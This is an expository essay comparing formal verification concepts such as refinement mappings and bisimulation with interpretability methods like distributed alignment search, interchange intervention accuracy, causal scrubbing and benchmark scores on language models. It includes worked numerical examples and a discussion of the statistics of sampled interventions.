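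Their own results concern *local* completeness, which requires no loss of precision for one given condition on the inputs. For instance, adding signs is locally complete when both numbers are positive. They prove that for any abstraction other than the two trivial ones, which keep everything or nothing, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that are locally complete for a given condition. So no general procedure can decide whether such an abstraction loses precision on a given program. For a particular network with finitely many inputs, the question can still be answered by brute force, as it was for the hierarchical equality network.

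## Abstraction functions written by provers and alignment maps learned from data

A programmer who stores a set in an array decides what the array represents, but nobody decides what a trained network's activations represent. A researcher can guess which neurons match which variable, but the number of possible groupings grows very fast with the size of the layer. There may also be no right grouping, since a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) proposed *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which instead uses data to learn the map between activations and variables.

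### A rotation by 20 degrees

They explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false, and there are two middle neurons:

H1 = cos 20° · x1 − sin 20° · x2

H2 = sin 20° · x1 + cos 20° · x2

O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The answer is True if O is positive, which is right for all four inputs. The simple algorithm copies p into a variable V1 and q into V2, and outputs "V1 and V2".

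The obvious alignment pairs V1 with H1 and V2 with H2. To test it, take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, and swap in the source's value of V1. In the algorithm, both variables are then true, so the answer becomes True. The network, with H1 taken from the source, still answers False:

| Run | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | False |
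| Source (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.079 | True |
| Base with H1 from the source | 0.598 | 0.940 | −0.263 | False |
| Base with Y1 from the source | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.079 | True |

The last row uses different coordinates. The middle neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers the inputs:

Y1 = cos 20° · H1 + sin 20° · H2 = x1

Y2 = −sin 20° · H1 + cos 20° · H2 = x2

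The researcher rotates the activations of the base and source runs, replaces the base's Y1 with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. The swap changes both neurons but only one of the two inputs they jointly encode. When V1 is aligned to Y1 and V2 to Y2, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

The neuron alignment is slightly wrong. For V1, it gives the right answer on 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs and fails only on the pair in the table. The paper does not give this count.

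### How the search works

In a real network the rotation isn't known in advance, so DAS learns it with gradient descent, the same method of repeated small corrections that trains networks. For a layer of 768 activations, the rotation is a 768 by 768 matrix.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many rotated dimensions each variable gets.
2. For some base and source inputs, the algorithm runs with the swap. Its output is the target.
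3. The network runs with the same swap in rotated coordinates. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is larger the less probability the network gives to the target.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to lower the penalty, and the cycle repeats with other inputs.

Training changes only the map, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The learned map is scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Choosing the number of dimensions by hand was tedious, and *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced that search with a learned mask that gives each dimension a weight between 0 and 1.

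For the hierarchical equality task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network and looked for the two variables of the usual algorithm in its first layer. The best learned rotation reached 100 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a brute-force search through groups of neurons and 50 percent for guessing.

### Hoare's function and the learned map

The programmer writes Hoare's abstraction function, which covers every array that satisfies the representation invariant, and each operation requires a correctness proof. Anyone can read the function's definition and see that the array [3, 5] represents the set {3, 5}.

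In DAS, gradient descent finds the rotation. Ordinary runs of the network determine the rest of the map, which nobody writes out, so it covers only activations that some input produces. The map is then tested by experiment on inputs that the search didn't use.

A refinement proof doesn't depend on where the mapping came from. The prover could guess it, copy it from a colleague or get it from an optimiser, because the proof checks it in every reachable state. The origin of a learned alignment map matters more, because gradient descent selected the map for doing well on the same kind of activation swap that is later used to test it.

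### What is left without the map

A deeper difference (the framing is mine, not from any paper) is that a refinement mapping is only a witness. If it satisfies RM1 and RM2, then every visible behaviour of the implementation obeys the specification's safety requirements. That conclusion can be stated without the mapping, so users of the system don't need to know what the mapping is.

So a complicated mapping does no harm to the claim. Even the impractical mapping in Lamport and Merz's completeness proof gives a conclusion exactly as strong as one from a two-line mapping. The visible variables map to themselves, so no amount of cleverness elsewhere can hide a wrong output. (A complicated abstraction function is still bad documentation, which matters to whoever maintains the code.)

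Geiger and colleagues (2025) also call an alignment a witness. But without the map, a causal claim such as "this direction holds p" means only that there is some way to read the network as the algorithm. How informative that is depends on which ways of reading are allowed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that an exact transformation guarantees that two models agree under matching interventions, but does not establish where in the network each variable is.

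In one of the DAS experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word entails the second. A second rotation then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying the first word and the other the second. This is a mild case of an alignment supplying part of the computation, because the network was storing the two words and the researchers' interpretation added the step from the words to "entails". The equality variables in the other experiment didn't split in this way.

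### A map that does the computing

The "p and q" network just adds two numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose someone claims that it instead finds V, whether exactly one input is true, and W, whether at least one is, and then answers "W and not V". That algorithm also gives the right answers, but the network doesn't use it.

If the map can be any one-to-one function, the claim passes every test. Give V the coordinate v, where 0 means false and 1 or 2 means true, and give W the coordinate w, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The following table, which is not from any paper, assigns each pair of coordinates to a state of the middle layer, written as (Y1, Y2):

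| v | w | (Y1, Y2) | Input that produces it | O | Network | "W and not V" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.800 | False | False |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.079 | True | True |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.202 | False | False |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.518 | False | False |
| 1 | 0 | (0, −1) | none | −2.398 | False | False |
| 2 | 0 | (−1, 0) | none | −3.082 | False | False |

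Any swap of v, w or both leads to one of these six rows, and the network and the algorithm agree in all of them. The last two rows never occur without an intervention, so the map could send them to any state that makes the network answer False. The table itself computes "exactly one is true" by listing the inputs for which it holds, and the network contributes only its final threshold.

No linear map can do this. In linear coordinates, the total H1 + H2 splits into a part v(x) from V's coordinate and a part w(x) from W's, which add up to 1.282·x1 + 0.598·x2 on an ordinary run. If V comes from (0, 0) and W from (1, 0), the algorithm outputs True, so w(1, 0) must exceed the threshold of 1.8, and v(1, 0) must therefore be below −0.518. If V comes from (1, 1) and W from (0, 1), the algorithm again outputs True, but the network's total is v(1, 0) + v(0, 1) + w(0, 1), which is less than −0.518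 + 0.598 = 0.08 and so below the threshold.

### Any algorithm and any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't a quirk of small examples. They allow the map to be any one-to-one function on each layer, and the interventions to use any values that inputs can produce, directly or after other such interventions. Their theorem is that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network for it, under five assumptions:

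- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

They prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for a newly initialised transformer, the usual architecture of language models, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to make every word the top choice, but they cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice. The "p and q" network satisfies all five assumptions.

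Sutter, Minder and colleagues also fix the maps for inputs and outputs, so an algorithm can only abstract a network that gives the same outputs. Put that together with the theorem, and under the first four assumptions the unrestricted causal claim is true exactly when the two systems compute the same function. It has shrunk to a claim about visible behaviour, which a refinement proof could establish without looking for variables at all. (That consequence is not spelled out in their paper.)

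The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The researchers compared three kinds of map: single neurons, rotations, and a *reversible network*, a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. On hierarchical equality with a trained network, rotations did well in the early layers and badly in the third, as in the original DAS work, while the reversible network did almost perfectly in every layer. Even when the network being studied had random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 percent.

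Their second task is *indirect object identification*. A sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers looked for this variable in Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learned the task, but with random weights, models of every size reached 100 percent IIA.

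Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be higher than the network's accuracy on the task because an interchange intervention normally combines two different inputs. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, whatever the alignment map, and a network that can't do the task still gets it wrong. A perfect IIA on such a network therefore means that the test contained hardly any swaps between identical inputs. Accuracy on ordinary runs is easy to report next to IIA, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues do, and an exact abstraction needs both to be perfect.

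An algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in its last step stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of map, short of what the theorem shows is possible. The researchers think their reversible network was too small. The first object does seem to be encoded in the activations, so a better map may exist that gradient descent did not find.

### Restricting the map

The most common answer is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. This rules out the roundabout account of "p and q". In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score also roughly followed the model's progress on the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right at about training step 3,000, and the linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, it scored almost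 perfectly at every step, including before training.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that this supports linear maps, but they say they can't justify it formally. The linear score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Also, a test that gives meaningful results only on the assumption that networks store concepts linearly can't be evidence for that assumption. A growing number of studies report concepts that networks store in other ways, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) worry that the linear hypothesis is too restrictive to build into the theory.

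A learned rotation can also fit chance structure in a network if there is enough of it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for the hierarchical equality task. The score stayed at chance level with small layers but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers.

Another option is to limit, or at least report, the map's complexity. In the Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only late in training, so the complexity needed for a good fit fell as the model learned. This trend is informative, but nobody knows what limit to set. Researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. They proposed tests of how much a probe can memorise and measures of its complexity, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider the debate unresolved.

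Generalisation to new inputs may be the most promising restriction, because a lookup table can't easily meet it. The theorem shows only that a map exists, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the score was low. However, the new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs. Their IIA figures all come from held-out test data, so the maps for random networks did well on unseen sentences with familiar names.

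Hoare's function doesn't have this problem, because "the set of all numbers in the array" is a rule that applies even to numbers nobody has tried. A learned map's low score on new names is evidence against that map, but the network may still have the variable, because another map might transfer.

### The subspace illusion and its successors

Doubts about linear maps predate the theorem. In 2023 Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an effect they called an interpretability illusion, which requires two directions in a layer. The first varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers. The second can change the output but is *dormant*, meaning that its value is the same on every input. Swapping values along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Swapping them along a direction halfway between the two does, which makes it look as if the network uses the concept there.

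The following arithmetic is not from the paper. If g is the ignored activation and n is the dormant one, which is 0 on every input, then the halfway direction has the coordinate (g + n)/√2. Replacing the base run's value of that coordinate with the source run's adds half the difference in g to n. With g = −1 in the base and g = 1 in the source, n goes from 0 to 1, and the output changes.

Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024, so Geiger is an author on both sides of the dispute. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 reply argued that an intervention may legitimately use directions that the network ignores. Grant and colleagues later judged each side partly right, distinguishing harmless changes from pernicious ones. They also added a penalty to DAS that keeps activations close to natural ones after a swap. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the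 penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy.

*Parasite Features* gives a version in which neither direction is dormant. Its example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and adds one neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Nothing reads this neuron, so adding it doesn't change the model's outputs. The example then tests the false hypothesis that gender decides whether the verb is "is" or "are".

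Let n be the value along the direction that actually controls the verb. The model writes "are" when n is positive, and n = −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". Swapping along the halfway direction again, from a "woman" source into a "man" base, raises n from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are", as the hypothesis predicts. An ordinary plural sentence could also give n = 0.5, so a check of n alone would not detect anything unusual. The swap also sets the gender neuron to 0, a value that no sentence produces, but nothing else in the model uses that neuron.

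By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, the false hypothesis still fails on ordinary runs, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" where the hypothesis predicts "are". Checking ordinary runs won't catch every false hypothesis. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in existing language models on two tasks, verb or pronoun agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that an explanation must match the model under intervention to be faithful, but that this match is not sufficient.

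### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) call the approach behind DAS "what-then-where", because the researcher picks an algorithm first and then looks for it in the network. The alternative is to find the *circuit*, the part of the network that produces a behaviour, and then interpret it. According to Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Méloux and colleagues showed that neither order leads to a unique answer, because one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits.

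This can happen with groups of neurons and no learned map. In the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the output is half of Y1 + Y2 + Y3. Grouping Y1 with Y2 gives the familiar account, in which the network adds the absolute difference of the inputs to their sum and halves the result. Grouping Y2 with Y3 gives another, in which it takes the larger of X2 and the average of the inputs, then adds half the amount by which X1 exceeds X2, if it does. This second account gives 4 plus 1 for inputs 5 and 3, and 5 plus 0 for inputs 3 and 5. Both accounts are worked out here, not taken from a paper, and both hold under every intervention on their own groups.

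It is not a problem in verification that a program implements many specifications. The clock with minutes implements both the hour clock and a clock that shows only minutes, and both proofs are useful. Multiple matches are a problem only when someone claims to have found *the* algorithm. The two accounts of the larger number are compatible, since both follow from the same three neurons. The roundabout account of "p and q" is worse, because it attributes to the network a step that only the map performs.

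Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what the algorithm is. For each network, they make variants by changing components that don't matter to the task, then compare activations up to a linear transformation. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two get a score near 1. They tested this on six hand-built methods for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting-based methods, but only 0.01 between sorting-based and counting-based methods. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.13 between the Pythia and GPT-2 families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The comparison is still linear, so it still depends on assumptions about how networks store information.

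### Two inputs, one activation

An alignment can also fail because the chosen part of the network holds too little information. Geiger and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the map is undefined if two inputs produce the same activations in a cell but need different high-level values.

In the network for the larger number, the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give Y1 = 2 and Y2 = 0. Those two neurons alone therefore can't encode a high-level variable that holds the first number, because the same activations would have to represent both 3 and 4. Y3 differs between the inputs, with values 4 and 6, and an expressive enough map over the whole layer could move that difference into the variable's cell. Such a map needs the inputs to differ somewhere in the layer, so the theorem assumes that no two inputs produce the same activations across a layer.

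Provers had the same problem with averaging system A and solved it by adding the history variable h, which records the inputs that A discards. A researcher could similarly add a neuron that records the information the network discards. The outputs would stay the same, and the map would be defined.

But interventions would reveal it. Suppose A has received 3 and −2, so its count is 2 and its total is 1. If someone sets h to ⟨10⟩ and then 5 arrives, A computes its average from the count and the total and outputs (1 + 5)/3 = 2, while B, with its own list set to ⟨10⟩, outputs 7.5. A prover may add h only because A's original variables never depend on it, so setting h can't change what A does.

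A prophecy variable fails in another way. When p is added to the system that can undo an input, setting p to "undo" while 3 is waiting stops the enlarged system from outputting the average. The real system has no p and can still output the average, so the intervention changes only the proof's model.

The gender neuron in *Parasite Features* is a history variable in this sense, since it records a fact about the input and no later computation uses it. Setting that neuron alone does not change the verb. It seems to affect the verb only when an intervention through the map also changes the value along the number direction.

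## Proof over all states and accuracy over sampled interventions

The map needs checking whether a person wrote it or gradient descent learned it. A refinement proof covers every state, but an interpretability researcher usually runs a sample of swaps and reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Calculations below without a named source do not come from any paper.

### Two kinds of claim

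The main condition on a refinement mapping, RM2, has to hold for every step from every state that satisfies the invariant.

Geiger and colleagues define IIA with a probability distribution P over interventions:

IIA = the probability, when I is drawn from P, that τ(Solve(M_I)) and Solve(M\*_ω(I)) have the same output

RM2 contains no probabilities, so one bad step makes it false, however unlikely that step is. IIA depends on P, which the researcher chooses. Two researchers who choose differently can get different scores for the same network, algorithm and map without either making a mistake.

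Because IIA compares only outputs, a swap can also succeed when an intermediate variable is wrong. In hierarchical equality, the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. If a swap should make the network represent both pairs as matching but instead makes it represent both as mismatched, the answer is still True and the swap counts as a success.

### Counting the cases

The handcrafted network for hierarchical equality is small enough to check completely. Its 81 inputs give 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps for each of the two variables, plus 531,441 two-source swaps. A computer that runs 1,000 cases a second would check them all in about nine minutes, with no need for estimates.

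A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens, and about 10¹⁸⁸ pairs of a base prompt and a source prompt. A computer that had tested a billion pairs a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷.

A proof avoids this because it covers all the cases at once. The averaging system B has infinitely many states, but its proof takes only a few lines because the same algebra works for every sequence of integers. Without such an argument, a researcher has to sample cases.

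Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 swaps independently from P and none fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The researcher can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate under P is below about 0.3 percent. That still allows some 3,000 failures in a million uses drawn from P. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million swaps without a failure.

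This calculation assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good is more likely to report a score that is high by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual interval with a *confidence sequence*, a range that remains valid however often the researcher checks.

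In one version, for each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler bets on the coming results at odds that would be fair if that value were right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler does so. In one of Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 93 swaps to confirm that a compressed network agreed with the original at least 90 percent of the time. A simpler method that also stays valid when results are checked repeatedly needed 1,219.

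### Failures that a sample can miss

Sampled interventions can miss failures on rare inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes every swap involving it fail. A sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such input. Pairing the 1,000 inputs with each other gives a million swaps, but doesn't make the sample any more likely to include one, because the swaps use only those 1,000 inputs.

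A researcher can look for failures by running more swaps like the ones that have already failed, but the plain average will then be too low. Asiaee corrects it by giving less weight to the swaps that the search made more common, so the result still estimates the score under P. In his experiments, the method was more useful for finding failures than for confirming good scores. For one compressed network that already scored well, it raised the number of swaps needed from 64 to 131.

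An adversary chooses inputs rather than drawing them from P. If one input in 100,000 is bad, a test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 1 percent chance of including one. An attacker who tries a million random inputs will find about ten, and most attackers would search more cleverly. A refinement proof covers every input, including the attacker's, provided that the description of the implementation includes everything the attacker can do.

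The distribution can also change without any adversary. Asiaee's compressed network keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each test takes two images and swaps each of the 256 units with a fixed probability. When that probability was 0.1, or about 26 units per test, the two networks agreed on 98.4 percent of tests. When only the probability was changed, to 0.5 or about 128 units, they agreed on 55.9 percent.

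The distribution of inputs can matter just as much. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements about who filled what with which drink, then asked about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps mostly supported this for the first three positions and the last, but not for the six in the middle.

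To simplify, suppose that swaps always work at those four positions and never at the other six. The IIA is then 40 percent if the questions cover all positions equally, and 100 percent if they cover only the first three statements. Li and colleagues therefore group the inputs by which swaps succeed between them, to show where the hypothesis holds.

### Checking a small instance completely

Model checking, such as running TLC on the server limited to five integers, comes between testing and proof. If the model checker finishes without finding an error, that small instance has none, even in states that a random test would reach once in a billion runs.

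Whether a model checker finds an error can depend on the instance it checks. In the earlier example, an array with room for 100 numbers is supposed to represent an unlimited set. If the model checker explores only runs with up to five additions, it will never fill the array, so it will miss the mistake. If the engineer also shrinks the array to three cells, the fourth addition reveals the mistake. Engineers can do this because the size of the array is a number in the description, and the error has the same cause at every size.

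A researcher can't shrink a trained network in this way, since a smaller one would have different weights and might use a different algorithm. But the researcher can shrink the set of inputs. For example, there are 10,000 ways to choose two numbers from 0 to 99, so a question that asks for their sum in a fixed wording gives 100 million pairs of base and source inputs. At 1,000 swaps a second, testing one variable on all of them would take about 28 hours. The result would be exact, with no need for a confidence level, but it would hold only for that wording. Mixing six wordings would raise the number of pairs to 3.6 billion and the time to about six weeks.

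### Scores on language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks and models. One part scores methods that look for a given variable in a model's activations. In an addition task, the variable is the carry from the ones digits to the tens. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the source has no carry, so swapping the source's carry into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

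Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations, did best overall. The table gives its IIA in percent, first as an average over the model's layers and then for the best layer:

| Task and variable | Gemma-2 2B, average | Gemma-2 2B, best | Llama-3.1 8B, average | Llama-3.1 8B, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about colours: answer letter | 95 | 97 | 94 | 100 |
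| Questions about colours: position of the answer | 77 | 93 | 77 | 91 |
| School science questions: answer letter | 88 | 94 | 88 | 99 |
| School science questions: position of the answer | 76 | 88 | 74 | 84 |
| Facts about cities: continent | 75 | 85 | 75 | 83 |
| Facts about cities: country | 57 | 67 | 58 | 64 |
| Facts about cities: language | 62 | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Two-digit addition: carry | 31 | 35 | 54 | 65 |

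A high score is easier to reach in some rows than in others. For the answer letter in the colour questions, swapping the entire activation vector, with no learned map, also reaches 100 percent in the best layer of both models, probably because the vector in some late layer mostly holds the answer. The city tests are harder because Mueller and colleagues balance them so that half of the swaps should change the model's answer and half should not. Therefore, a method that never changed the answer would score about 50 percent, as does swapping the entire vector.

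For the carry, an intervention that does nothing would score lower, about 25 percent. In half of the tests, the source is a random sum, so the swap should change the answer about half of the time. In the other half, the swap should always change it. Gemma's 31 percent therefore isn't much evidence of a carry. Mueller and colleagues judge Gemma's result to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama.

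The benchmark removes every case in which the model answers the base or the source question incorrectly. This keeps the model's errors from counting against the explanation, but the scores then cover only questions that the model answers correctly. Gemma got 65 percent of the additions right. A refinement proof would also have to cover the other 35 percent, unless the specification excluded them.

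Some of the tests are small. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a later competition on the same benchmark, lists only 50 items in each test set for the colour questions, compared with 1,188 for the easier science questions. If 50 independent swaps all succeed, the failure rate could still be almost 6 percent. Reporting the best layer also tends to overstate the method's accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

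In the competition, one team added nonlinear functions to the training of DAS. On Llama, the best layer's score rose from 83 to 89 percent for the continent, from 64 to 79 for the country and from 70 to 79 for the language. The score for the carry stayed at 65. Arad and colleagues call for more checks that such methods find variables already in the model instead of creating them through training.

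Scores for the same variable can vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues also looked for a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B, using a version of DAS that trains on several attributes at once. Their IIA on new inputs was 14.3 percent, compared with 63 percent in the table, probably partly because of the method and partly because of the mix of swaps.

Li and colleagues also found groups of cities, mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking, within which about 98 percent of swaps worked. But if both cities are English-speaking, the right answer after the swap is still English, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. They conclude that the map separates a few large language groups but doesn't capture language in general.

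### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed *causal scrubbing*, an earlier test based on resampling. A hypothesis consists of a simple causal model and a statement of which parts of the network correspond to which variables in the model. The test replaces activations with ones that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a part that supposedly detects whether the input is even. The researcher replaces its activation with one from a different even input and expects the same output.

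Geiger and colleagues point out that the test changes every connection in the network. A connection that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take its new value from any random input, but one it treats as relevant must take it from an input that gives the corresponding variable the same value.

One intervention on the handcrafted network runs it on the input (square, square, triangle, pentagon) but sets the second pair's neurons to the values they take on an input whose second pair is (square, triangle). The two shapes differ in both the original and the substituted second pair, so the answer should stay False. It does, although the first output moves from 0.130 to 0.162.

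Since causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should have no effect, it never tests a prediction that a swap will change the answer. A hypothesis can also be so detailed that any network passes. If it claims that every part of the network depends on the exact input, the only permitted replacement is the activation that was already there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction and places between them a third method, which checks agreement only one step after the intervention.

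Even so, causal scrubbing has been a hard test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models whose weights are mostly zero, which should make them easier to explain, but its explanations don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, even one of the test's two requirements was much harder to satisfy than *mean ablation*, which replaces the activations outside the explanation with their averages.

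The paper uses mean ablation instead. In response to the objection that averages can put a network into unnatural states, it argues that such states matter only if the explained part depends on what was replaced, and that they should then usually hurt performance and make the explanation look worse. It acknowledges that averaging may remove variation the model needs. As a partial check, it confirms that removing the parts identified as important destroys performance.

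The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because it handles every path through the hypothesis separately and the number of paths grows exponentially. If each of 20 layers offers two ways forward, there are over a million paths.

### The case for sampling

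A sampled swap runs on the trained model itself, with all its weights and the computer's actual rounding, whereas a refinement proof is about a description of a system. If the description omits something, such as the limited size of an array, the system can fail even though the proof is correct. Researchers can also sample swaps without understanding why the model works, so they can apply the method as readily to a model with 8 billion parameters as to one with eight neurons.

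A failed swap is also more decisive than a failed proof attempt. When a prover can't complete a refinement proof, the implementation may still be correct, and the proof may only need a stronger invariant or an auxiliary variable. But a single swap that produces the wrong output shows that the algorithm, under that alignment, is not an exact abstraction of the network.

A failed swap rejects the algorithm and the alignment as a pair. In the "p and q" network, one failed swap ruled out the neuron alignment, although the algorithm was right. For the carry, nobody has found an alignment that works, and Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the models have no carry variable or store it in a form that can't be found with a rotation.

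## Behavioural pseudometrics and approximate causal abstraction error

One wrong output shows that an algorithm isn't an exact abstraction of a network, but not how far off the algorithm is. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show this either. If the algorithm gives 42, a network answer of 41 lowers IIA as much as an answer of 7. Verification researchers had the same problem with systems involving probabilities or physical quantities, and began measuring the distance between two systems instead of only checking whether they match. Numerical examples below without a named source do not come from any paper.

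### Matching in both directions

A simulation lets one system match the steps of another. A *bisimulation* is a relation between the states of two systems that works in both directions. Whenever it relates two states:

- an observer sees the same thing in both;
- for every step the first system can take, the second can take a step that leads to a related state;
- for every step the second system can take, the first can do the same.

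Two systems are *bisimilar* if a bisimulation pairs every starting state of each with some starting state of the other.

Systems can have the same visible behaviours without being bisimilar. In an example from Girard (2013), *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, one system outputs 0, then 1, then either 2 or 4. The other has the same possible outputs, but its choice between 2 and 4 is fixed a step earlier, when it moves to one of two states that both output 1. From the state that leads to 2, it can't match the first system's move to 4. Hesselink's systems K and L differ in the same way. For deterministic systems, which have at most one possible step for each input, having the same visible behaviours is equivalent to being bisimilar, as Girard and Pappas (2007) point out in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*. A neural network is deterministic in this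 sense.

Exact matching is too strict for probabilistic systems. In *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) note that a slight change to one probability stops two systems from being bisimilar, so a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 doesn't match one with probability 0.5001. Their practical example is a telephone exchange component that detects faulty connections. It responds to alarms from a system whose workings are hidden, so engineers described the alarms by probabilities and showed that the component behaves correctly with extremely high probability. They then wanted to know whether it could replace an ideal component that it doesn't match exactly.

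Equivalence is not transitive if two systems count as equivalent whenever their probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A system with probability 0.50 is then equivalent to one with 0.58, and 0.58 to 0.66, but 0.50 is not equivalent to 0.66. A distance avoids this problem because it only requires the distance between the first and third systems to be at most the sum of their distances to the second.

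### A distance for random systems

The distance is a *pseudometric*, so it can be zero between two different systems, in this case bisimilar ones. Chen, Clerc and Panangaden (2025) describe the change as a move from a qualitative notion to a quantitative one.

van Breugel (2016), in *Concurrent Probabilistic Systems*, defines such a distance one step at a time. Two states with different labels have distance 1. If the labels agree, the distance is the average distance after one step, when the two systems' random steps are paired up as favourably as possible. The pseudometric is the smallest function that satisfies these rules.

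Suppose two machines are both labelled "running". The first finishes or fails with probability 0.5 each. The second finishes with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4. The best pairing of their outcomes lets both finish with probability 0.5 and both fail with probability 0.4. With the remaining probability 0.1, the first fails while the second finishes, and these states have distance 1. The machines are therefore 0.1 apart.

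Desharnais and colleagues had defined a distance differently, using a family of expressions that give each state a number from 0 to 1. The simplest expression gives every state 1. From an expression f, one can build another whose value is c times the average of f after a given action, where c is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. Cases where the action fails to happen count as 0 in the average. Other rules cut off values at a threshold or take the smaller of two values. The distance between two systems is the largest difference between the values that any one expression gives their starting states. Desharnais and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the systems are bisimilar.

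If one system takes a step with probability p and the other with probability q, the distance is c|p − q|. If both systems first take a step with probability 1, the distance falls to c²|p − q|, so c discounts differences that appear later.

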